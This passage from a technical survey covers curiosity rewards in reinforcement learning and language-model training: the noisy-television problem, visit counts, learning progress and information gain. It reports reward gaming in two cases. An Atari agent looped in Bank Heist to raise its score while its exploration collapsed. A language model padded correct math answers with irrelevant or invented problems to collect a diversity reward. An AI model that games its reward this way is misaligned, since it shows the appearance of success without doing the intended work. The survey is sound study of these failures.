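A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second. If the average squared error is e, the best choice is v = e/λ. The predicted variance therefore equals the average squared error at λ = 1, a tenth of it at λ = 10, and ten times it at λ = 0.1.

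The network fits v to its current errors, including those that more learning would remove, so v can include removable error as well as noise. The researchers acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate the two cleanly, and that estimates of v become unreliable in unfamiliar places, the very places a curious agent should visit.

The first tests used MiniGrid, a set of simple tile-based worlds, with four or six rooms. An otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer places with this noise, and random network distillation also did badly. The noise barely affected the aleatoric mapping agents or the agents rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble, a group of forward models that train separately. The models in an ensemble should all eventually predict 0.5 for a coin flip, and once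 they agree, the agent gets no reward for watching it.

The team then ran tests in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* with no task reward. An extra action replaced the next frame of the game with randomly chosen photographs. This trapped the agents with inverse-dynamics features, as expected, but also those with random network distillation or ensembles. This is probably because a predictor can learn eight channels, but with a huge supply of photographs nearly every picture is new, so its error stays high. Ensembles did even worse in *Mario* when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. Only the aleatoric mapping agent kept making good progress.

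That success depended on the settings. In MiniGrid with λ = 0.1, an agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. At λ = 1, the value at which the predicted variance should be right, it found 85 without the television and only 5 with it. The researchers explain that MiniGrid observations are sparse, which makes the network predict too little uncertainty unless λ is lowered. In *Mario*, the setting that worked best without a television took the agent a distance of 1,092. With a television, the same setting took it only 451, the shortest distance of any setting they tried. Someone who does not know in advance whether an environment contains a noisy television would have trouble choosing a setting.

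The same project found a natural trap in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and re-enters it. An agent with inverse-dynamics features learned to keep driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

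This behaviour raised the agent's game score because, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain, a bank sometimes reappeared directly on top of the car, which earned points. They measured exploration separately, by how much of the maze the car covered, and found that coverage dropped sharply just as the score began to rise. The agent would have looked successful to anyone who checked only its score, so earlier studies that used game scores to measure curiosity could have missed traps of this kind.

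When the researchers added the variance estimate to the inverse-dynamics agent, it avoided the trap and covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. A pixel-based version learned that the police only chase cars that rob banks, and in some runs it explored undisturbed for extremely long periods. In one run out of five, it stopped exploring.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Hou and colleagues still called robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. They argued that aleatoric mapping agents need a great deal of data before they can filter out noise reliably, so noise dominates early exploration. Hou's team prefers to reward improvement in predictions instead.

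*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) goes back to subtraction, using an agent that moves around a 30-by-30 grid where each cell displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same pattern, which the agent's model can learn, while each cell in the other half shows a random pattern on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the model's distance from the true pattern can't fall below √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much error will remain on each cell after training. The agent's reward is the model's current error minus that estimate.

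After 35,000 steps the researchers measured the model's average error on the learnable half alone:

| How the agent explored | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Reward for raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Random movement, no curiosity reward | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
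| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the first number means that the agent that pursued raw prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the world. It spent almost all of its time among the random cells. An agent that moved at random did far better, though the open grid makes that easy because an aimless agent soon wanders into the learnable half.

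Random network distillation produced both results in the same world. When it measured the novelty of the pixel patterns, every random pattern was new, so the agent stayed with them. When it measured the novelty of the agent's position, the random cells became as familiar as any others. Whether the noisy television traps an agent can therefore depend entirely on which observations the designers use to compute the reward.

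The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model had learned the fixed patterns. That answers Hou's complaint about slow filtering, at least in this grid. But the paper has no results for video games or other complex environments, where a critic would have much more to learn.

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, with noise that depended on the agent's actions. In three MiniGrid tasks, success rates fell to nearly zero for agents using inverse-dynamics features and for agents using random network distillation. Only the two methods using ensemble disagreement, one of them the team's own, kept solving the tasks. Pathak's features could be expected to fail under this kind of noise, and the results confirm that random network distillation does not solve the problem in general.

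The results were less uniform in simulated robotics tasks. In a maze that a four-legged robot had to learn to walk through, noise stopped the inverse-dynamics agent near the start, although it had explored much farther without noise. Random network distillation also stalled there, but it had done poorly in the same maze without noise, so noise was not the only cause. In a puzzle with nine buttons, random network distillation kept most of its performance, and the inverse-dynamics agent lost only some of its own. The team ran the competing methods with their original settings instead of tuning them for these tasks, which may have made some of them perform worse than they could have.

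Joseph and colleagues describe ensembles as immune to the noise "by construction", because the models' disagreement about a random outcome disappears with training. That is true once the models have seen enough data, but photographs and random pixels trapped the ensembles in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*. The ensembles in the newer study predicted a compressed representation of the world instead of whole images, which may have left them less noise to disagree about. But one of the two ensemble methods still performed somewhat worse with the noise in the robot's maze.

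*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. The agent visited every state of a 256-by-256 grid that included a noisy region. Because the noise was confined to that region, the test doesn't show what the agent would do with a button that produces noise wherever the agent is.

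## Visit counts and novelty

With a count reward, the agent counts how often it has been in each state and gets more reward in states it has visited less. Like random network distillation, this doesn't depend on predicting what comes next. The reward for watching a tossed coin soon shrinks, because the agent keeps seeing the same outcomes. Whether the reward for watching a television also shrinks depends on when the agent treats two pictures as the same, which the designer decides.

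### Counting with a square root

The usual count reward is

r_curiosity = 1/√N,

where N is the number of visits to the state, including the present one. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. When an agent estimates an average from N samples, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the reward follows how wrong the agent could still be about that state.

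The rewards from a single state never reach zero, but their sum grows slowly, to roughly 2√N after N visits. An agent that visits one state 10,000 times collects about 199. If it spreads those visits evenly over 100 states, it collects about 1,859. A count reward therefore favours variety, whether or not the agent learns anything from it.

For images, which hardly ever repeat exactly, the pseudo-count of Bellemare and colleagues replaces the tally with a density model, a program that gives each image a probability based on the images seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current image, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that image once more. If the model worked like a tally, with N sightings of this image among n images in all, then

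ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.02, and one more viewing raises this to 0.03. Then N = 0.02 × 0.97/0.01, or 1.94, so the image is nearly new. If the viewing raises the probability only to 0.0201, N is about 196. The starting probability is the same in both cases, but a model that has seen many such images barely changes when it sees another. In the Atari experiments the bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is about 0.036 for the nearly new image and a tenth of that for the familiar one.

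Bellemare's team tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The chicken reached the top of the screen 1,285 times, with the cars in different positions, so a search for identical screens would have missed many of the repeats. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true count. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken had occupied about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but an exploring agent mostly needs their order to be right.

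### What counts as the same state

Suppose an agent that keeps exact visit counts watches the eight-channel television, which switches channels at random. After 800 switches, it has seen each channel about 100 times, and each switch earns a reward of 0.1. After 80,000 switches, each one earns 0.01. Eventually, almost any unexplored corridor offers a larger reward.

If the channels are replaced with static on a screen of 1,000 pixels, each black or white, there are 2^1000 possible pictures, or about 10^301, so the agent will almost certainly never see the same one twice. Every frame counts as a first visit and earns the full reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps watching.

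A density model can change this result. Suppose the model treats each pixel separately and learns how often it is white. After n frames of static, one more viewing multiplies the probability of a given pixel's colour by about 1 + 1/n, and the probability of the whole picture by about (1 + 1/n)^1000. When n is large, the formula gives a pseudo-count of roughly n/1,000. The model barely distinguishes one frame of static from another, so after 100,000 frames, a picture the agent has never seen has a pseudo-count of about 100 and earns only 0.1.

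With a different density model, even the eight channels can stay rewarding for ever. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration* assumes that each new observation changes the model less than the last. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which tried a more powerful neural network as the density model, repeats this requirement. If the model instead always moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new observation, older observations steadily lose their influence, and the pseudo-count of each channel settles at about 12. Every switch then earns a reward of about 0.29 indefinitely.

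Designers can also tell the agent which features of the world to count. An agent that counts only its position on a map gets no extra reward for watching a television, but it also gets none for finding a new key or opening a door. The designer therefore has to know in advance which differences matter, which a curiosity reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Novelty as distance

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this choice by counting an observation as new only if the agent would need more than k steps to reach it from any observation it remembers. Changing the TV channel takes one step, so the new picture should earn no reward, however unpredictable it is.

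The agent starts each episode, meaning each attempt at the task, with an empty memory. A neural network compares the current view with every remembered view and estimates whether the two are within k steps of each other. It learns this from the agent's own experience, with pairs of views from nearby moments as positive examples and pairs from distant moments as negative ones. The bonus is

b = α(β − C),

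where C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the current view is to memory, while α and β are constants. With β = 0.5, a view with C = 0.1 earns 0.4α and a view with C = 0.9 costs the agent 0.4α, so running in circles loses reward. The agent stores a view only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. Without that rule, every view would be one step from the last stored view and nothing would ever be new.

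The researchers tested this in three-dimensional mazes where the standard set of actions included firing a gadget that marks the walls. An agent rewarded for prediction error, using the features of Pathak's team, learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that the marks should be predictable in theory, but that predicting them apparently requires more knowledge of physics than the agent has.

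With no task reward at all, the agents got these scores for the area they covered:

| Curiosity reward | Area score | Area score without the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Episodic curiosity | 475 | 492 |
| Count of map squares visited | 796 | 795 |

The prediction-error reward was worse than no reward. Taking away the gadget hardly helped, and the researchers suspect from videos that the agent then got stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. The agent in the last row, unlike the others, received its true map coordinates, so its result shows how well a count can work when the designer chooses what to count and gives the agent that information. In a separate task that involved collecting good objects, even this agent sometimes ran around too much and missed some.

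Episodic curiosity can still reward randomness. Savinov and Lillicrap call it only "less prone" to this kind of self-indulgence, and their example is a television with a limited number of channels, all of which end up in memory. If the pictures never repeat, the network has to classify two images that are new to it as one button press apart. When it fails, it rates each picture as far from everything in memory, and the agent earns the bonus. Random network distillation failed on endless photographs for a similar reason.

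Savinov and colleagues used the 90th percentile of the similarity scores between a view and the agent's memories, because comparing each view with only its closest memory made the method too sensitive to the network's mistakes. This leaves another gap, since a view that is close to fewer than a tenth of the memories can still count as new. Random events could also take the agent to places that really are far away. A lift that opens on a random floor would keep producing distant views until every floor was in memory, and the agent would earn those bonuses again in the next episode because its memory is wiped between episodes.

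The researchers chose k, the percentile, the threshold and when the agent forgets, and each choice affects what the agent can exploit. The paper nevertheless describes an agent that "rewards itself with a bonus". The researchers also concede that switching channels might deserve to be called curious, but they object that it does not help the agent reach the goal.

### The alarm environment

A count reward can fail even when it is clear which states to count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, shows this in its main environment, which has only four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3. The best policy for the count reward does not collect the one useful piece of information available there.

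The environment is a machine fitted with an alarm. The alarm may stay silent for ever, or it may ring a single time, at a moment the agent can't know in advance. At the start the agent makes a permanent choice:

- **Inspect.** The machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays blank, which the agent observes as a 0.
- **Play.** The machine reveals nothing about the alarm, but the display stays on. One button makes it show 0 or 1, the other makes it show 2 or 3, and a fair coin decides between the two.

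After the start, the agent alternates between observing the display and observing the alarm. The alarm observation is 1 if the alarm is ringing and 0 otherwise. An agent in either mode will notice the alarm when it rings. The agent knows from the outset how the display works, so it can't learn anything by playing with the display.

To compare two policies without relying on intuition, the researchers ask whether the history collected under one could substitute for the history collected under the other. Someone receives the first agent's complete record and must produce a fake record that looks as if the second agent had collected it. They may use coin flips, but they don't know which kind of alarm the machine has, so their method must work for every possible alarm. The error is the largest difference, across all events and alarms, between an event's probability in the fake record and its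 probability in the genuine one.

An inspecting agent's record passes this test perfectly, because the forger can copy the alarm observations, choose buttons as the playing agent would, and flip coins for the display. The reverse is impossible, because a playing agent that has heard nothing for a million steps has the same record whether its alarm will never ring or will ring on the next step. The forger has to invent the answer that inspection would have given. If they write "never" with probability p, they are wrong with probability p when the alarm rings late and 1 − p when it never rings, so the larger error is at least 1/2. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is exactly (1 − s)/2, however long the agent collects observations.

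For the count reward, the researchers gave the agent a simple density model that starts with one imaginary sighting of each label. The pseudo-count then equals the number of real sightings plus one. An inspecting agent sees at most two observations other than 0 in its whole life, namely the answer at the start and the single ring. Almost everything it sees adds to the same tally, so over H steps it can earn at most

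2√H + 2.

An agent that keeps pressing the button for 2 and 3 divides its observations between those labels and the silent alarm's 0. It earns at least

2√(2H − 4) − 4.

These limits are 18 and about 18.3 at H = 64, and 202 and about 279 at H = 10,000. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the expected count reward skips inspection. The true threshold may be lower, since 64 is only where this proof starts to work. Over an infinite horizon, every policy's rewards sum to infinity and average zero per step, so neither the total nor the average favours playing or inspecting.

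The surprise reward, −log₂ p, has the same flaw at every discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent initially gives the alarm an even chance of ever ringing, inspecting and playing each produce 2 bits of surprise at first. Inspecting produces one bit from the answer and one from a random colour, while playing produces both from a label chosen at random out of four. An answer therefore earns the same reward as a coin flip. Afterwards, the active display yields 1 more bit each time the agent looks at it, and the blank display yields none. With γ = 0.9, those extra bits are worth about 4.7 at the start. The alarm is also at least as surprising, on average, to an agent that has not inspected. Making the agent more far-sighted only increases the value of playing.

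The fault lies in the reward function, not in the training. Viteri and colleagues trained no agents for these results. They worked out mathematically which policies earn the most reward, so a better algorithm or more training would only bring an agent closer to skipping inspection. A real agent might still happen to inspect during trial and error, and the proofs don't cover what it would learn in the process.

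The playing agent arguably loses very little. The researchers assume that the alarm has a 1/2 chance of being silent and that, if it does ring, each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the chance that the alarm will still ring is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that the average uncertainty disappears, but the worst-case error stays at 1/2 because there is always some later alarm that the agent hasn't ruled out. Still, the count reward favours playing because the display shows more labels, which has nothing to do with how soon the uncertainty about the alarm is resolved.

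The objection also doesn't apply to the paper's smaller environments, where an agent that misses the information at the start can't get it later. One of these has three states. A "test" action leads to one of two final states, depending on an unknown fact about the environment, and a "random" action leads to either with equal probability. State-visitation entropy rewards an agent for spreading its visits evenly over the states. Because the unknown fact is fixed, "test" always leads to the same final state, while "random" spreads visits over both, so the policy that maximizes this reward is to choose "random".

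Skill diversity rewards an agent for learning several skills that an observer could distinguish by the states they lead to. With two skills, only one can use the informative action, because otherwise both could end in the same state. Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes, favours the active display because pressing its buttons has an effect.

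| Reward | Environment | What every best policy does | Error in reproducing the informative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Alarm | Never inspects | 1/2 |
| State-visitation entropy | Three states | Never takes the informative action | 1/2 |
| Skill diversity | Five states | Takes the informative action at most half the time | Between 1/4 and 1/2 |

The empowerment result holds for discounted rewards and for the long-run average. The same paper examines rewards for changes in belief, using an example with four hidden bits, and constructs an objective that always ranks the more informative policy higher.

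These environments are tiny, and the researchers built them to expose the problem, so they provide little evidence of how often it arises in practice. But they do show that a count reward can fail even when the agent counts the right things. The agent in the alarm environment counts correctly, but its reward measures how varied its observations are, while the designer wanted it to find something out.

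### Count and surprise rewards for language models

A language model's answers pose the same counting problem as static. Almost any long piece of reasoning is a new sequence of words, so counting exact matches would make nearly every answer look novel. Dai and colleagues first tried a coarser count. They turned each answer into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, sorted the lists into cells, and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same few cells or their neighbours, so nearly all of them looked familiar.

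Other papers have looked for a better measure of sameness. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring novelty from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Count Counts* (2025) keeps a count-based bonus for reasoning but rejects the older pseudo-counts, partly because they make it hard to process many answers at once.

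Dai's team gave up on counts and rewarded surprise instead, within limits. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over the words of an answer, where p is the probability that the model gave to each word. It enters the reward as follows:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the cap, α scales the surprise, and ω falls during training. If a wrong answer scores −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1, even the most surprising wrong answer can score at most −0.67. The bonus helped only when its weight fell during training. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the model scored 48.2 both without the bonus and with a bonus of constant weight. It scored 50.6 when the bonus stayed strong early in training and then dropped abruptly.

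As a side effect, the bonus also kept the model's confidence useful as a guide to whether its answers were right. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Because the bonus is smallest for confident answers, confident mistakes received the lowest total rewards. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a similar reward for improbable reasoning steps, with a penalty to keep a few extremely improbable words from dominating it.

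Dai's team guarded against the risk of worthless text, and *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual case. The paper's reward is for diversity, which is closely related to novelty but compares an answer with other answers to the same question instead of with past experience. The model writes several answers, and a separate program turns each into an arrow of length 1 whose direction represents its meaning. The reward grows with the volume that the arrows span. For two answers whose arrows have similarity c, it is proportional to log(4 − c²), which is about 1.10 when the answers are identical and 1.39 when they are unrelated.

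The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems with this reward, plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant material. In one case it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then went straight on to a multiple-choice question about the last digits of sums of powers of 5. The check on the answer ignored everything else in the response, so the extra text made the response less like the others without lowering the reward for correctness. The model therefore collected both rewards in full, whereas an agent watching a noisy television loses time it could have spent reaching the exit.

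Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question, so that irrelevant text would count for less. The model adapted by adding text related to the question. After correctly adding up a man named Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* argues more generally that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

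Replacing the check on the final answer with a reward model stopped the padding. A reward model is a second neural network that scores the quality of the whole response. Rewarding diversity then helped. At one setting, the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 87.9 to 93.3 per cent, and its accuracy on a single attempt rose slightly, from 76.8 to 77.7 per cent. The balance between the two rewards still mattered. On a test of following instructions, changing the formula to give diversity more influence roughly doubled one measure of variety but cut the quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

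A simpler safeguard is to give the bonus only to correct answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, do this and also cap the bonus. They offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, but such proofs hold only if the bonus cancels out by the end of the answer. By their derivation, the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished answer, slightly discounted. The model therefore gets a higher reward for the more unusual of two correct answers, so any protection has to come from the cap and from limiting the bonus to correct answers.

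*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus for correct answers whose reasoning is improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Because the copy never changes, a strange but correct answer would be rated just as improbable on its thousandth appearance as on its first. The method therefore compares each answer only with other correct answers to the same question, so an oddity they all share earns no advantage. Restricting the bonus to correct answers stops a model from earning it with wrong nonsense, but would not have stopped Chen's model, which gave the right answer first and added the nonsense afterwards.

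## Learning progress and information gain

An agent can get prediction-error rewards from randomness and count rewards from variety, so researchers have also tried rewarding learning itself. In theory, an agent gets no learning-progress or information-gain reward for watching static. But it can still get these rewards by learning trivial things, and some versions give a larger reward to an agent that learns less.

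### The steepness of the learning curve

Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 was to reward changes in the reliability of the agent's predictions. The idea is easiest to see on a learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of training. Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens. The first shows a moving pattern it can learn, the second shows static, and the third is blank. The agent's model trains for four rounds on whichever screen the agent watches. The error reward equals the error at the start of each round, and the progress reward equals the drop in error during the round.

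| Screen | Error in bits per frame, at the start and after each round | Total error reward | Total progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 8, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Static | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's error on static stays high, so static yields no progress. The pattern yields 2, 3, 2 and 1 bits of progress, with the most in the second round, when the error falls fastest. These rewards always add up to the first error minus the last, so the pattern can never yield more than 8 bits in total, however long the agent watches. A source can keep producing rewards only if it changes or the agent forgets.

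Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restates the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed, and a compressor, a program that looks for regularities, tries to encode this history in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is a compressor's success in this sense, because one short formula replaces a great many separate records of falling apples. The reward is the number of bits saved when the compressor improves:

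r_curiosity = C(old, h) − C(new, h),

where C(old, h) and C(new, h) are the numbers of bits that the compressor needs for the history h before and after the improvement. If it needed 900 bits before and needs 700 now, the reward is 200. Both terms use the same history, because otherwise every new observation would look like a step backwards.

Schmidhuber calls both darkness and white noise boring because an agent cannot improve its compression of either. A history of sitting in the dark already compresses to almost nothing, and no compressor can shorten a history of white noise. He therefore rejects the usual definition of surprise in information theory, under which white noise is maximally surprising.

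### Paying for changed beliefs

For information gain, the agent needs a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. If an observation changes the probability of world w from q(w) to p(w), the gain is

Σ p(w) log₂ (p(w)/q(w)),

summed over all the worlds. It is zero when the beliefs stay the same. Schmidhuber's group was using a reward of this kind by 1995.

Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Tails, which has a probability of 1/4, would prove that the coin is fair, for an information gain of 1 bit. Heads would raise the probability of two heads to 2/3, for a gain of about 0.08 bits. The expected gain from the first toss is about 0.31 bits, and the expected surprisal is about 0.81 bits. The other 0.5 bits are noise, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, and a fair coin produces 1 bit of randomness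 per toss.

Once tails has come up, the agent knows the coin is fair. Every further toss still brings 1 bit of surprisal but no information gain, because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs. The expected gain over all tosses cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty of 1 bit.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau adapted AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Orseau's agent, which the paper describes as completely autonomous, has no task reward, and its only goal is to explore its world. It seeks observations to which its combined hypotheses give a low probability.

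That works in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis predicts one definite observation. If the agent sees something to which it gave a probability of 1/4, it can discard the hypotheses that predicted something else, which held three quarters of the total weight. Less probable observations are therefore more informative. In a world with real randomness, even the correct hypothesis gives each frame of static a tiny probability, so the agent can't rule out any hypothesis by seeing one. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent may take noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

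Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced improbability with information gain. They proved that the new agent, KL-KSA, does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal was perfect prediction might enter a sealed, dark room, where every observation is the same. KL-KSA would have no reason to enter, because it could learn nothing there.

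In the MIRI interview, Orseau also argued that knowledge, unlike other rewards, cannot be faked. An agent can't plant new knowledge for itself to find, because it already knows what it would plant. He was "not 100% sure", but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. The argument requires an agent that never forgets and can work out everything that follows from what it knows. KL-KSA is an ideal agent of this kind, but no computer can run it exactly when its hypotheses include every computable environment.

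### Learning progress monitoring

Practical systems have to approximate. Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations of information gain are too expensive for images, and propose measuring learning progress with two networks instead. The first, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in the same situation. The reward is

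log(expected old error) − log(actual new error),

where, strictly, the first term is the average of the logarithm of the old error. Suppose the error model expects an old squared error of 0.04, and the updated dynamics model has an error of 0.02. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69. With static, the error model soon learns how large the errors usually are. A frame that happens to be easy earns a little, a hard one costs a little, and the average is about zero.

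With the logarithm, halving an error gives a reward of 0.69, however small the error already was. As a side effect, the total reward is no longer limited by the size of the first error, so an agent could in principle keep collecting reward by improving predictions that are already nearly perfect.

Hou's team offers a proof that, up to a constant factor, this reward is at least as large as the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound does not establish that, because the experience with the larger reward could still have the smaller gain. The proof also assumes that random noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false in a maze with one noisy television. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

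The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random picture of some digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The aleatoric mapping agent of Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracts an estimate of the noise from its reward. That reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds of picture until then. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that seem far in time from everything in the agent's memory, and its reward stayed higher for the random pictures.

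The second experiment was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one version a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and in another the "do nothing" action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The learning-progress agents visited 1,434 places on average with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any competitor. According to the paper's text, they also came first in the maze without noise, but in its figures EDT came first, with 1,276 places. The reported averages imply about 1,269 for learning progress, so the two were nearly equal.

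The team also tested a simulated car in a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations.

| Curiosity reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
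| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME (scaled distance between successive states) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but four of the other six methods did better than it without noise. Its lead over the ensembles in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied by about 15 points from run to run.

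On Atari games, learning progress came first in four of six comparisons. Noise from random photographs lowered its score by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders*, while EME, the strongest method there without noise, lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress agent began to score within 20 million steps, and random network distillation needed at least 40 million to reach a comparable score. The experiments support the claim that rewarding progress protects an agent from noise, but not that it explores best when there is no noise.

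### Learning that nobody wants

An agent rewarded only for real learning can still get reward by learning worthless things. Schmidhuber proposed compression progress both as a design for machines and as an explanation of human curiosity, art and jokes. Looks (2010) responds in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* with a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk.

A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose an agent sees a 2,000-bit sequence generated from a 1,000-bit seed that it can look up. Before the agent reads the seed, its compressor finds no pattern and stores all 2,000 bits. Afterward, the compressor can store the seed and the short program instead, which saves nearly 1,000 bits. With a million-bit seed and a two-million-bit sequence, it would save nearly a million.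 By this measure, looking up a long enough seed is a greater discovery than any law of physics, though Looks remarks that most people would find it very uninteresting.

The objection depends on whether the compressor is penalized for computing time. If it isn't, learning the seed saves nothing, because the compressor could store the first 1,000 bits or so of the sequence with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. If there is a small, logarithmic penalty for time, learning a seed of n bits saves only about log n bits. But trying every 1,000-bit seed would take about 2^1000 attempts. The principle was meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't run that search and so can be rewarded for looking up seeds.

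Unlike an agent watching the noisy television, the agent that reads the seed does learn something, because it can now predict a sequence that it could not predict before. The reward has measured what it was supposed to measure, and the complaint is that the knowledge isn't worth having. Looks therefore suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and positive weight for books or human faces, but somebody then has to decide which data are important.

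*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* raises another objection, which holds even with unlimited computing power. A machine has two buttons. One reveals a fixed but unknown fact about the machine, coded as 0 or 1, and the other tosses a fair coin. Whichever button the agent presses first, the machine repeats that result forever. The agent's history is a single unpredictable bit followed by copies of it, and the agent can't tell from these observations alone whether the bit was a fact or a coin toss. Swapping the buttons' functions would not change the average compression reward that any policy earns.

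Any policy that earns the maximum reward and starts with the informative button is still optimal after the wires are swapped, but it then learns nothing. So for at least one of the two wirings, an agent can earn the maximum reward without learning the fact. Information gain does distinguish the buttons, at 1 bit against 0, but only because the agent's list of possible worlds already specifies which button is which. A compressor with the same background information might also choose correctly.

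### Signs and instalments

Learning progress can also be negative. Suppose the agent has learned the moving pattern, so its error is 0, and then the pattern changes and the error jumps to 8. The progress reward for that round is −8, so the agent learns to avoid the screen just when it has something new to learn there. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should explore more when its errors rise, whether the task has changed or the agent has begun to forget. They recommend rewarding the absolute value of the change in error, so that a rise of 8 gives the same reward as a fall of 8. They cite supporting results from machine learning and some evidence about people.

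Rewarding the absolute change in error brings back part of the old problem, though. An agent has to estimate its error from a limited number of frames, and with static this estimate might go 8.2, 7.8, 8.2, 7.8 and so on. The signed changes cancel out, but the absolute changes give a reward of 0.4 at every step, indefinitely. Averaging over more frames would shrink these rewards but not remove them. The agent can also gain reward by forgetting the pattern and relearning it. Under the signed reward, it loses 8 bits and then regains them, whereas under the absolute reward it gains 8 bits both times.

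A designer may be able to avoid these problems by measuring progress in other ways. Chartouny and colleagues conclude that there is no canonical formula for progress, and they list versions based on the agent's competence at its goals or on the precision of its internal model.

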